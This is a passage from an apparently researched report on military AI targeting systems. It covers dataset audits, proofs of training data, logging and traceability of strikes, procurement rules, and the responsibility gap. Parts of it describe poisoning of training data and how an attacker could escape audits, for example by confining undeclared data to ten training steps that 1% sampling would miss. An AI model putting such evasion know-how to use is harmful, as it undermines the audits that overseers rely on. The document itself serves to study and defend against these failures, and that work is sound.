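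Undeclared extra data are harder to catch, because auditors cannot test a model on examples they don't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one stretch of training on web text, the model's numbers changed by a suspicious amount, and retraining confirmed the difference. But a modest addition in a few stretches would escape detection, and they say the method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. They tested only language models. Image models are often trained on the same pictures many times, so the second check might need changes.

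*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the method also fails when the developer does not know all the data in advance, for example when a model keeps learning during use. It lists the reverse task of proving that a model did not learn from certain data as a problem for future research. A ministry would need that proof if it had banned a compromised collection.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address both additions and exclusions by recording training as it happens. At every step, their software stores a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the model in a signed chain of records. It also replays a random share of the steps to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. On language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, replaying 1% of steps almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research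 had found sufficient for poisoning. Training took at most 19% longer in the largest setting tested.

In those tests, the undeclared data was spread evenly through the run. If an attacker confined the data to ten steps, replaying 1% of the run's steps would miss them all about 90% of the time, although such a brief change might have less effect on the model. A ministry could replay more steps, but this would take more computation. The faster version of the system also relies on the developer being unable to forge or alter the hidden program that signs the records. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption.

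Contractors may refuse to show an auditor any of their data. A zero-knowledge proof would let a contractor prove a statement about the data without revealing it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer cryptographically commits to a dataset and a model and proves that the model was trained on that dataset. Auditors can later ask for a calculation on the hidden data, such as a count of the images labelled "bus", with a proof that the answer is correct.

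Proofs of a whole training run are still at the prototype stage. Liu and Sharma cite one that takes just under a second per training step for a model of 10 million parameters, about 1/200 the size of their own largest model. *ZKPROV* (2025) reduces the computation by proving only that a model learned from a dataset approved by some authority, without proving every training step.

Another option is secure hardware called a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that protects a program from interference and signs a statement of which program is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that a developer could use one to show that a prohibited dataset was not used in training. It reported in April 2026 that the technology did not yet work across several AI chips at once, but by August *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell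 GPUs* (2026) had described a system that did. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) considers it often impractical to train a model entirely inside the sealed area on older machines, where only the main processor has one. Many image recognition models are small enough to train on one modern chip, so this method may be easier to use for targeting systems than for the largest language models.

Even a strong proof only links a model to a dataset, and the dataset can still be wrong. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) states that its method does not cover a developer who forges the dataset. If half the objects labeled as launchers in the declared data were really buses, a perfect proof would confirm only that the model was trained on those labels.

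### What governments and developers do now

Anyone can follow the NSA guidance, but it is advisory and does not require anyone to hire an auditor. It recommends that users consider requiring data and model suppliers to certify formally that their products contain no known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a weak promise, because a supplier that never checked could honestly sign it. The guidance also recommends getting more from suppliers where possible, including test results showing how well their filters work, but describes filtering large web collections as a "best-effort endeavor".

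Documentation is the most common practice. A dataset's makers may write a data statement describing the data and where it should and should not be used. A system card extends a model card to the surrounding software. Sidhpurwala and colleagues found no common format for system cards, which makes products hard to compare, and say that people still write most of the content by hand. They also note that more than half the entries on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, have incomplete documentation. An auditor can use a well-written card to decide what to check, but the card is still the developer's own account.

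Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, tested American procurement rules by taking an invented AI programme through the planning stage of the Defense Department's main route for buying software. They found weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing models or deciding when to retrain. Other official documents cover some of this, but each programme office has to find them and decide how to apply them. The exercise examined only the written rules, so some offices may do better in practice.

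The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs the nearest thing to an outside check on military recognition models. NGA (2024) announced it as a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, or AGAIM (GEOINT is intelligence from maps and images). It evaluates the methods and robustness of a programme's development and testing. This is broader than a dataset audit in some ways, but the announcement does not mention relabelling a sample of the training images.

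In 2026 the agency extended the scheme to companies. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports that a campaign to accredit computer vision models would run until 21 July. It also quotes the agency's deputy director as saying that the agency "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build the most advanced models from scratch. According to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026), accreditation takes 90 days and could give companies an advantage in winning contracts. This possible advantage gives companies a good reason to take part, but it also makes it important that some of them fail. A published failure rate would help outsiders judge how strict the scheme is.

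### Who could audit secret data

NGA, the accrediting agency, also has an interest in the results because it supplies recognition models to troops through Maven. It probably has more expertise in judging satellite imagery than any other American body, but someone else should check its models.

Military testers are one group that could audit a targeting dataset. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* describes an American system in which contractors and government bodies test the same product at different stages and with different aims. The government's testers are separate from the developers, which makes them more independent but can leave them without the contractor's training data. The government may also be unable to share its own secret images with the contractor. A test office can audit a dataset only if the purchase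 contract gives it access. Recent cuts have also made the office's job harder.

An inspector general, the official who investigates waste and misconduct inside an American department, is better placed to demand documents, and reports to Congress as well as to the department's head. The inspector general can establish whether an audit took place and whether anyone suppressed its findings, but would probably have to borrow analysts to judge whether a blurred shape is a launcher. Those analysts might come from the unit under investigation.

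Outsiders with security clearance, such as university researchers or national laboratory staff, could bring skills that the military lacks. Their independence depends largely on who pays them and who can end the contract. A company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, so the ministry should appoint the auditor and receive the full report at the same time as the company.

An ally auditing the dataset has a strong reason to be careful if its own forces will act on the model's results. It may also notice assumptions that the dataset owner's staff all share, such as a loose definition of a militant. But governments guard the details of their sensors, and an ally that depends on the owner for intelligence may be reluctant to complain. If the ally contributed some of the images, it would also be checking part of its own work.

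Secrecy limits all of these auditors less than it might seem. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer could first give the auditor only hashes of the data, then supply the full data on an isolated computer that both sides trust. With a hash tree, the developer would have to reveal only the records that the auditor picks. The public could then learn the sample size, the number of errors and the definition the auditors used, without seeing any images. Even a classified report is useful if the auditor can send it to someone who can keep the model out of service.

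### Audits and urgent retraining

The most practical objection to a 90-day review is that an army at war cannot wait that long. If an enemy repaints its launchers and the model stops detecting them, commanders will want a retrained version within days. The review would leave troops with a model known to be failing, and the launchers it misses can also kill people.

Much of the audit does not need repeating, however. If the original million images have passed, a program can use their hashes to confirm that none has changed, and people need to examine only the additions. The NSA guidance calls for new validation whenever new data enter a model, but does not require relabeling the old data each time.

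Small additions are also easier to audit. Suppose a new batch contains 5,000 images and a saboteur has altered 250 of them. A random sample of 300 would include about 15 altered images, and the chance of missing them all is far below one in a million. Relabelling 300 images takes one analyst about five hours. If the 250 had instead arrived unnoticed among a million other images, a random sample of 3,000 would have missed them all almost half the time. As before, sampling works only if the analysts can recognise the alteration.

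Engineers should also run the retrained model on the old test images. CIGI calls this regression testing, which checks whether a change has made the system worse at something it did well before. For example, a model that has learned the new paint might now mistake fuel tankers for launchers. If even these checks would take too long, the commander could approve the model for use in one region for a few weeks while the full audit continues.

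Continuous retraining is harder to audit because there is no obvious time to do it. In MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, Rear Admiral Michael Baker describes a cycle in which computer vision examines images first and helps analysts decide which ones to look at. The analysts' observations then go back into the AI systems. This supplies new labels quickly, but they are not independent of the model. If the model misses a launcher and no analyst opens the image, nobody labels the launcher, and the next version may learn to miss it too. An auditor would have to include images the model passed over and have people examine them without seeing the model's marks.

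## What records would trace a strike back to its causes

An audit examines a dataset before anyone relies on a model trained on it. After a mistaken strike, investigators have to work backward from a destroyed building to the causes of the strike. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which data, model version, settings and human decisions led to a given result.

Traceability differs from explainability, which concerns why a model's internal computation produced its answer. Suppose a model mistakes a bus for a launcher. A trace could establish that version 4.2 gave this answer at 09:14, from a particular video frame, with 91% confidence, and that an analyst accepted it two minutes later. It would not show why the bus misled the model. Researchers can often only partly explain how a neural network's millions of internal numbers produce an answer. An army can still trace a model's results,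 because recording versions and approvals doesn't require such an explanation. Conversely, an engineer might show that a model reacts to long shadows but be unable to tell whether that model was running on the day of the strike.

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which version of the chatbot answered the customer, which instructions and settings were active, who approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. In many organisations, this information is spread over test records, configuration files and email threads. A military investigator needs the same information, plus the original sensor data and the age of the intelligence.

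### The official principles

The Department of War, then called the Department of Defense, adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One is that AI should be "traceable", meaning that relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and that methods, data sources and documentation should be transparent and auditable.

NATO's 2021 principles combine "explainability and traceability" under one heading. AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, with the help of review methods, sources and procedures. JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, implements five principles from 2022, none of which is titled traceability. The closest is "understanding", which requires the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs.

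The American wording is the most useful to an investigator because it covers data sources and documentation as well as people's understanding. But all three principles rely on some form of the word "appropriate", and none specifies what records an army must keep about a particular strike. A ministry could satisfy the British principle with good training courses and still be unable to find out which model version flagged a building.

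NATO kept its principles when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. The US Department of Defense's 2020 principles also appear to be in force, though their position is weaker than it was. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 version of the department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, incorporates their text. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the directive does not cover systems that are not weapons. That probably excludes Maven, which recommends targets but does not fire on them, although the 2020 principles apply to all of the department's AI.

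In January 2026 a new AI strategy from the Department of War (2026) redefined "responsible AI". Its section on the term is mainly about keeping models free of ideological "tuning" and of suppliers' limits on lawful military use. The section orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, but neither mentions nor repeals the 2020 principles. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, or by early September. The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not mention traceability. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and no new version appears to be public.

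A principle in a directive is also easier to set aside than a law. The January strategy created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, so Congress could protect record-keeping by writing it into law. S. 4682, a 2026 Senate bill published on GovInfo, would require weapon systems to record target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions in enough detail for a review after an attack. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee put a similar duty to record target selection into its draft of the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

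### The minimum record

To trace a recommendation, an investigator would need at least these records:

| Record | What it should contain | What it could help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset and model versions | The exact model, and every dataset engineers trained it on | Which training examples could have influenced the answer |
| Software configuration | Confidence threshold, filters, instructions to any language model | Whether someone had lowered the threshold that week |
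| Sensor input | The original frame or radar image, with time, place and angle | Whether the object was recognisable at all |
| Intelligence records | Each entry used, its source and when someone last confirmed it | Whether staff relied on outdated information |
| Output | The class, location and confidence, or the full text of a summary | What the software reported |
| Alternatives shown | Other possible classes, other targets, warnings | Whether users could see any doubt |
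| Viewing | Who opened which items, and for how long | What evidence reached each reviewer |
| Changes | Every edit, with its author and reason | Whether a person corrected an error or introduced it |
| Approval | Who approved what, when and on what conditions | Who made the decision |
| Outcome | What the weapon hit and what later evidence showed | Whether the identification was right |

A model's name is not enough to identify its version. The January strategy calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, so a model that summarised the evidence in March may no longer be available when an inquiry opens in September. A supplier that runs a model on its own computers can also change it without changing its name. The White House memorandum would help, because it tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially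 modify a model without the government's knowledge and approval. The army should also keep a copy of each model, or secure a contractual right to have one kept. Without a copy, nobody can run the model again on the original image.

When a language model writes a summary, the system should store it, since the same model may write a different one the next time. The system should also store the documents the model received, so that investigators can tell whether the model invented a statement or copied it from a faulty report.

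Dates on intelligence records can be misleading. If a clerk corrects the spelling of a place name, many databases give the whole entry a new date, so an observation from 2016 may look like one from 2026. The record therefore needs separate dates for when it was last edited and when someone last confirmed the facts. It also needs to identify the database the entry came from, because a correction in one database may never reach another, a problem that recurs in the Minab case.

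A long viewing time does not prove that an officer studied the image. An officer can leave a page open for ten minutes while talking on the telephone, and officers who know that the system times them have a reason to leave pages open. But if the log shows that an officer approved a target without ever opening the image, that is strong evidence that the officer did not examine it.

Staff will probably leave the outcome blank more often than any other entry, because recording it means going back to a strike that everyone else has finished with. A program should not fill it in from the target's original label, because that would hide any mistake.

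### Bills of materials, provenance models and logs

Engineers already have tools for storing most of this. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program. An AI bill of materials adds the datasets, the training settings and any model the developers started from. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose linking these lists to model cards and giving each known AI hazard a standard identifier, like those already used for security flaws. If an army learned that a dataset was faulty, it could then search its lists for every system built with that dataset.

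MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use "to generate or test software". The rule is about AI that helps programmers. The records might show which model wrote part of a targeting program, but the rule does not clearly cover the images used to train the program's recognition model.

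A bill of materials describes a software release but not how anyone used it. Two headquarters could run the same release with different confidence thresholds. Investigators need a record of events to connect a release to a particular strike.

W3C PROV, a standard that the web's main standards body published in 2013, provides a common vocabulary for such a record. It has three kinds of item:

- An entity is a thing, such as an image, a label, a dataset version, a model or a target folder.
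- An activity is something that happens over time, such as labelling, training, detection or approval.
- An agent is whoever bears responsibility for an activity, such as an annotator, a company or a commander. PROV also allows a program to be an agent.

Standard relations connect entities, activities and agents. An activity "used" one entity and "generated" another, and it was "associated with" an agent, who may have "acted on behalf of" someone else. For example, a detection run used model 4.2 and a video frame, and generated a detection. An earlier training run used dataset version 7 and generated model 4.2. An annotator labelled part of that dataset on behalf of a contractor. A program can follow these links from the detection back to the annotator, or from the annotator forward to every detection that depended on their work.

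The links are useful only if nobody can change them without being detected. Hashes, which can protect a dataset, can also protect a log. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone later edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. But someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash or delete the last hundred entries. To make such tampering detectable, the army can send the newest hash to an outside body every hour. The hash is a short code that reveals nothing about targets but would expose any later change to the entries it covers.

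Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing human decisions in the same log as technical events. If someone approves a model, waives a test or restricts a system to one region, the log would record who made the decision, why, and what it covers. They built a software library that adds such a log to language model development with modest extra work. They also point out that no single organisation controls a model's whole history, so the log has to record each handover and still be usable when a supplier provides only some of the information.

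### Tracing one strike backward

Suppose, in an invented case, that a missile hits a yard where a bus company parks its vehicles. The command's records allow an investigator to take these steps:

1. The weapon's log gives the coordinates and the number of an entry on the approved target list.
2. The approval record shows that the commander approved this target along with 40 others. The commander opened its one-page brief for 48 seconds but did not open the image.
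3. A language model wrote the brief, which states that two sources agree that the yard holds missile launchers. They are a detection from 18 May and an intelligence record from March.
4. The May detection came from recognition model 4.2, which gave "launcher" a score of 91% and "bus" 6%.
5. An analyst filed the March record after accepting a detection by model 4.1. Nobody had confirmed it from any other source.
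6. Engineers trained both models on dataset version 7. The investigator searches it for long vehicles from that region and finds that many came from labelling batch 17. When analysts relabel the batch, they find that 300 of its 2,000 images show buses labelled as launchers.

The two detections in the brief came from models trained on the same wrong labels, so they were not independent sources and their agreement added almost no evidence. No reviewer could have seen this in the brief, but a program can detect it by checking whether two pieces of evidence have a common origin. Such a program could also warn the staff before a strike.

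The trace still does not prove that batch 17 caused the error, because the model might have mistaken these buses for launchers anyway due to the camera's angle. Since the original frame survives, engineers can test this. They train five models on the original labels and five on the corrected ones, varying only the random starting numbers within each group, and run all ten on the frame. Suppose all five models trained on the original labels classify the buses as launchers and the other five classify them as buses. If the labels made no difference, this exact split would occur by chance only once in 252 cases, so it would be strong evidence that the wrong labels caused the misidentification.

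They would not be the only cause of the strike. The analyst who filed an unconfirmed detection contributed to it, as did whoever designed a brief that counted two related detections as independent sources. A commander could have opened the image but did not. An investigator can find these points in the trace, and then has to judge how much each of them mattered.

Missing records would end the inquiry early. If the log recorded the model in step 4 only as "current version", the investigator could not tell which dataset to examine. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) met a similar obstacle when they traced the software that recommends posts on the social network X, which has published about 615,000 lines of its code. They started with a user's list of posts and followed each decision back towards its source. They could go no further at 13 places where the code depends on a model, service, list or setting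 that X has not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, particularly where X had introduced its language model, Grok.

Unlike these researchers, military investigators can question engineers and demand files, but they still need to check which parts of a system were in use. X's published code contains parts that the current system no longer uses, including 36 references to settings that would have looked like further gaps without this check. A military system may also contain old models and databases, so an investigator should first confirm that a component was in use on the day of the strike.

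### Tracing the faulty batch forward

Once the investigator has found batch 17, the most urgent task is to identify the other targets it may have affected. The investigator can do this by following the same links in the other direction.

Suppose that dataset versions 7 and 8 both contain the batch, and that engineers trained models 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 on them. Over ten weeks, analysts accepted 900 launcher detections from these models. Any of the 900 could be wrong because of the batch. The staff run a model trained on the corrected labels on all 900 stored images, and it disagrees with 60 of the original identifications:

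| Where the 60 doubtful identifications led | Number | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A strike, including the one at the bus yard | 12 | Investigate each strike |
| A place on a target list, awaiting a decision | 20 | Suspend the target at once |
| An intelligence record only | 28 | Mark the record as unconfirmed and find out who has used it |

The 20 waiting targets should come first, because those mistakes can still be prevented. The 28 records need a further search, since other analysts may have cited them in new target folders. People should also check a sample of the remaining 840 detections, because the corrected model can still make mistakes.

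Retraining alone would have prevented new errors of this kind but left all 60 old identifications in place. Without the links, the staff would know that a batch was bad but not which entries depended on it. They would have to recheck every launcher that any model had ever reported, which they would probably not do during a war.

### What American purchasing rules require

An army can keep these records only if it asks for them when it buys the software. Lugo and Davis tested the Pentagon's purchasing rules on an invented programme called Targeting AI, partly modelled on Project Maven. Targeting AI combines optical images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and it has to work near the front with poor communications. For comparison, they also invented an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

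For both programmes, they asked at each planning step whether the rules told the buying team what to write down, who was responsible and what would trigger a decision. They rated the guidance "explicit" if it contained a direct instruction of this kind, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was nothing meaningful. The ratings for Targeting AI were:

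| Concern | Rating | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance and rights | Partial | Minimum requirements for the data's origin, label quality and dataset versions |
| Testing | Explicit | Nothing essential, but the AI-specific advice is in supplementary documents |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A required link from datasets and models to the software in use |
| Maintenance over time | Partial | Set triggers for retraining and renewed approval |
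| Human oversight | Partial | A required document or review point |

The same rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner. It uses established data with known owners, and ordinary version control can connect each release to its code. For Targeting AI, the rules on protecting the software were strong, but they did not clearly require a record linking each release to its data versions, training settings and model. After a targeting failure, the team might therefore be unable to tell whether poisoned data, a hacked program, a compromised model or a faulty supplier component caused it, or to return with confidence to an earlier version that worked.

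Lugo and Davis included the 2020 AI principles among the documents they examined, so their findings are also evidence that principles achieve little by themselves. They recommend requiring a programme's planning documents to record the chain from data to model and include an annex describing the training data.

Only one analyst assigned the ratings, the member of the pair with experience of defence purchasing. The pair therefore could not measure how often two experts would agree, and they ask readers to treat the results as structured judgements. Some ratings could easily have been different. The analyst rated testing "explicit" only because supplementary guidance was counted, and a stricter reader might have chosen "partial". The rating for maintenance may also be too high, because it counts M-25-22, a White House purchasing memorandum written for the government as a whole. NSPM-11 describes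 the companion memorandum, M-25-21, as covering systems outside national security. If M-25-22 has the same limit, it would not apply to a targeting system.

The finding on traceability is firmer because anyone can check whether the documents contain the requirement. But the collection dates from November 2025, so it does not include the January strategy or the September instruction on software.

### The EU's logging duty

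Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. For most of these systems, the Act states the purposes of the log and lets the developer decide what it contains. But the logs of systems that identify people at a distance, such as by matching faces in street-camera footage, must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

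Those requirements closely match several rows of the minimum record for a strike. They omit the model's version, the alternatives shown and the outcome, although other parts of the Act require developers to document their models. Organisations that use high-risk systems must normally keep the logs for at least six months, which would be too short for many military inquiries.

None of this applies to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the Act's introduction, this is because international law is the more suitable framework for military AI. But the law of armed conflict has no comparable list of what software must log. A European police force using software to find a suspect in a crowd will therefore have a clearer duty to keep records than a European army using similar software to find someone to attack.

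If a company sells the same system for both civilian and military use, the exclusion does not exempt the product from the Act, so it must still include the logging function. The army does not have to switch logging on, but it would be hard to argue that logging was technically impossible.

### Objections to keeping the records

Armed forces have good reason to keep such records secret. A collection of images that a model got wrong would show an enemy how to hide launchers, and the approval log would contain the names of officers an enemy might want to find. But secrecy doesn't prevent a dataset audit, and it need not prevent an inquiry either. An army could publish how many strikes it tried to trace and how many it traced to a cause without revealing any target.

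Some of the secrecy also goes further than classification requires. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The document is unclassified, but the department has not released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. The new doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. Investigators of a strike by such a system would depend even more on its log, because there might be no officer who remembers choosing the target.

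Communications at the front are a more practical difficulty, but a system does not have to transmit everything at once. Suppose a drone's software raises 600 flags a day and stores a two-megabyte image and two kilobytes of text for each. Over a slow radio link of 100 kilobits a second, sending all the images would take about 27 hours, while sending the text would take about a minute and a half. If five of the flags led to nominations, sending their images would take about 13 minutes. The drone can send hashes of the other images during the flight and transfer the images themselves when it lands. If the enemy shoots it down, the army loses those images but still has the text for every flag and the images behind every nomination.

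A log is harder to trust when the body under investigation keeps it. As with labels, hashes do not show that an entry is true, and they cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. Bekavac and Mayer note a similar problem with published code: outsiders cannot confirm that it is the code a company actually runs. An investigator can compare the log with records that other people control, such as those from the drone operator, the weapon and the air traffic controllers. If a missile left an aircraft at 14:10 and the targeting log contains no approval, the gap is evidence. The outside body that receives the hashes must also be independent enough to report a missing one on the day it was due.

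Perhaps the most likely failure is that an army keeps all the records and nobody reads them. At 5,000 targets a day, the rate Manson gives for Maven with language models, no staff could review every entry. They would not need to if a program could search the log for every target that depends on a faulty batch or an old intelligence record, but someone would still have to start the search. Lugo and Davis cite evidence from high-reliability software organisations that failures recur when lessons stay informal and are not connected to later decisions.

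Regular drills would reveal problems before an inquiry does. Each month, an independent team could choose 20 targets at random, including some that looked like complete successes, and try to trace each back to its training data and intelligence sources. If six can't be fully traced because no one stored the model version, the command would know what to fix. The drills would also find some mistaken identifications that nobody had complained about, including places on a target list that had not yet been struck.

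## What responsibility requires of the person who approves a target

A complete log identifies who approved a strike, but whether that person deserves blame for a mistake depends on what they knew and could have done about it. Philosophers since Aristotle have treated control and knowledge as the basic conditions of responsibility. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) writes that people are responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among suitable alternatives.

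Knowledge here includes what people should have known. An officer who could have opened an image of a bus depot with one click, but didn't, can't use ignorance of the buses as an excuse. The excuse is much stronger if the system offered no image or the officer had only 20 seconds to decide. A criminal court would also consider intent, but a person can be morally to blame for carelessness alone.

### What a reviewer needs

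To meet these conditions, a reviewer most obviously needs time. To check the yard full of trucks from the first section, a reviewer would have to open the latest image, find out when someone last confirmed the intelligence record, look for signs of civilian use and read any conflicting reports. A reviewer who has time to read only the one-page brief can check that it is consistent but cannot tell whether it is true.

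The reviewer also needs independent evidence. In the hypothetical strike on the bus yard, the brief's two sources both came from models trained on the same wrong labels. At least one source should be produced without the software, such as a report from someone who has seen the site.

Reviewers' judgment may be less independent of the software than they think. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after researchers took it away, and also applied its bias to ambiguous cases. A command could guard against this by having some analysts examine images without ever seeing the software's recommendations.

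Reviewers need to know where their neural network fails, though they don't need to understand how it works. In the launcher example, 85 of every 100 flags were wrong. A reviewer who knows that will check the image when the system flags a launcher, while one who sees only "launcher, 91%" may accept the label without checking. The most useful warning is specific to the case, for instance that the camera was 45 degrees away from any angle in the training data.

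Finally, a reviewer must be able to refuse. A reviewer whose only alternative to approving a target is explaining the delay to a general has less control than they appear to have on paper. Reviewers should be able to send a target back for more evidence routinely and without penalty. A low refusal rate is hard to interpret, since it may mean that the list is good or that reviewers are afraid to object. As with dataset auditors, a command can test reviewers by planting errors, say ten in a list of 200 targets, and counting how many they reject.

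### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers doubt that any such arrangement can work once machines learn for themselves. Matthias argues roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that keeps learning during use changes in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict.
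3. So there will be harm for which it is unfair to blame either of them, and nobody else is a better candidate.
4. Society will not give these machines up, so it faces a "responsibility gap".

One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Another example, closer to targeting, is a system that detects lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers have accepted extra false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. An expert could confirm each diagnosis, but the system exists because these areas have no expert. An army that buys recognition software because it has too few analysts has a similar problem.

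Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turns the gap into an argument against a class of weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and asks whom to try for the crime. The argument has these steps:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The candidates are the programmers, the commander who sent the weapon and the machine.
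3. The programmers are not to blame if they warned of the weapon's limits, or if it learned to do something they could not predict.
4. The commander is not to blame if the weapon really chooses its own targets.
5. The machine cannot answer for anything, because punishment makes no sense for something that cannot suffer.
6. It is therefore unethical to use the weapon.

Sparrow defends the opening premise by arguing that the least respect we owe an enemy is for someone to accept responsibility for the decision to kill. The dead person's relatives are entitled to know who that was and why. He accepts that any war includes some deaths for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that would make such deaths typical. His closest comparison is with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be held fully responsible for what they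 do.

### Replies to the argument

According to Sparrow, armed forces prefer to say that an officer who uses an unpredictable weapon accepts the risk, just as a gunner accepts that some shells will miss. He finds this odd for weapons promoted as "smart". The more autonomous a weapon is, the more its commander has to answer for choices the commander did not make.

The reply is stronger if it holds the officer responsible for taking the risk rather than for the particular death. A drunk driver doesn't choose to hit a pedestrian and may have little control at the moment of impact, but did choose to drive. An officer who uses a poorly tested model over a crowded city has made a similar choice. If the officer tested the model carefully and it failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, the death is closer to an accident. Some deaths would still be nobody's fault, but that is also true of some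 deaths from artillery.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015), Champagne and Tonkens propose that someone could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, in exchange for a prestigious office. The victims' families would then know whom to confront. But the agreement doesn't give that person control over the machine or knowledge of what it will do, so punishing them for an unforeseeable failure would still be unfair. The agreement seems better suited to lesser duties, such as explaining what happened, arranging compensation or resigning.

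Other critics reject the search for a single culprit. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command solves the problem because it already distributes responsibility. The invented strike on the bus yard fits this view, since an annotator, an analyst, the designer of the brief and a commander all contributed to it. But each of them can say that someone else was supposed to check. Sharing responsibility works only if a command assigns each check to a named person beforehand, so that one person answers for the age of the record and another for what the image shows.

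*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that Sparrow's argument is flawed and that fully autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Even if that is right, it does not settle how carefully an officer has to check a particular target.

### When the software only recommends

Maven and similar platforms recommend targets to people, which removes much of the difficulty of assigning responsibility, because a commander makes the decision and we need not ask whether a machine can be guilty. Sparrow agrees that requiring human approval avoids his dilemma for a time, but he expects the pressure for speed to end that requirement.

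He adds that a version of the problem remains whenever people depend on AI for the facts behind their decision. His example is a fighter pilot whose display converts raw radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. A pilot who fires because of a wrong icon has still made the decision, but based on information there was no time to check.

Matthias's argument applies less well to recognition models. His hardest cases are machines that keep learning while they work, but a recognition model can stay fixed between versions, so testers can measure how often it is wrong. That error rate matters a great deal to someone approving a strike, although Matthias dismisses such figures in the case of lifts because a good average doesn't guarantee against an error. An officer who knows that 85 of 100 flags are wrong and approves a strike based on one flag has been reckless. If only one flag in 1,000 were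 wrong, and the officer had also checked the other evidence, a mistaken strike would be mostly bad luck.

When software only recommends targets, the responsibility gap arises when reviewers lack the time or evidence to check them, and is not inherent in the software. The people who set the daily number of targets, the size of the review staff and the contents of the brief determine how much time and evidence reviewers get, and should answer for those choices.

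The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that in practice the nearest human operator of an automated system may take the blame for a failure over which they had little control, which protects the system and its makers. Drawing on accidents such as the crash of Air France Flight 447, she coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. Sparrow similarly worries that finding someone to answer for an autonomous weapon may mean punishing an officer unfairly.

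Good records could lead investigators to blame the reviewer and overlook whoever set the workload. The log records who approved the 300th target of a shift, to the second, but the decision to give one person 300 targets may be in a staffing plan that no investigator requests. The approval record should therefore include the reviewer's workload that day, any deadline, and the name of whoever set them.

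### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners who want to prevent such gaps often call for "meaningful human control", the idea that people should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that merely having an operator "in the kill chain" is too loose a requirement, because operators get limited information and little time, and the way a system presents its results can bias them.

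*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines "meaningful human control" more precisely by two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts on which those reasons depend. For example, the system should indicate that there are children at the target if, and only if, there are. A system that always answered "no children" would be right whenever there were none, but it would fail this requirement because it would give the same answer if children were present.

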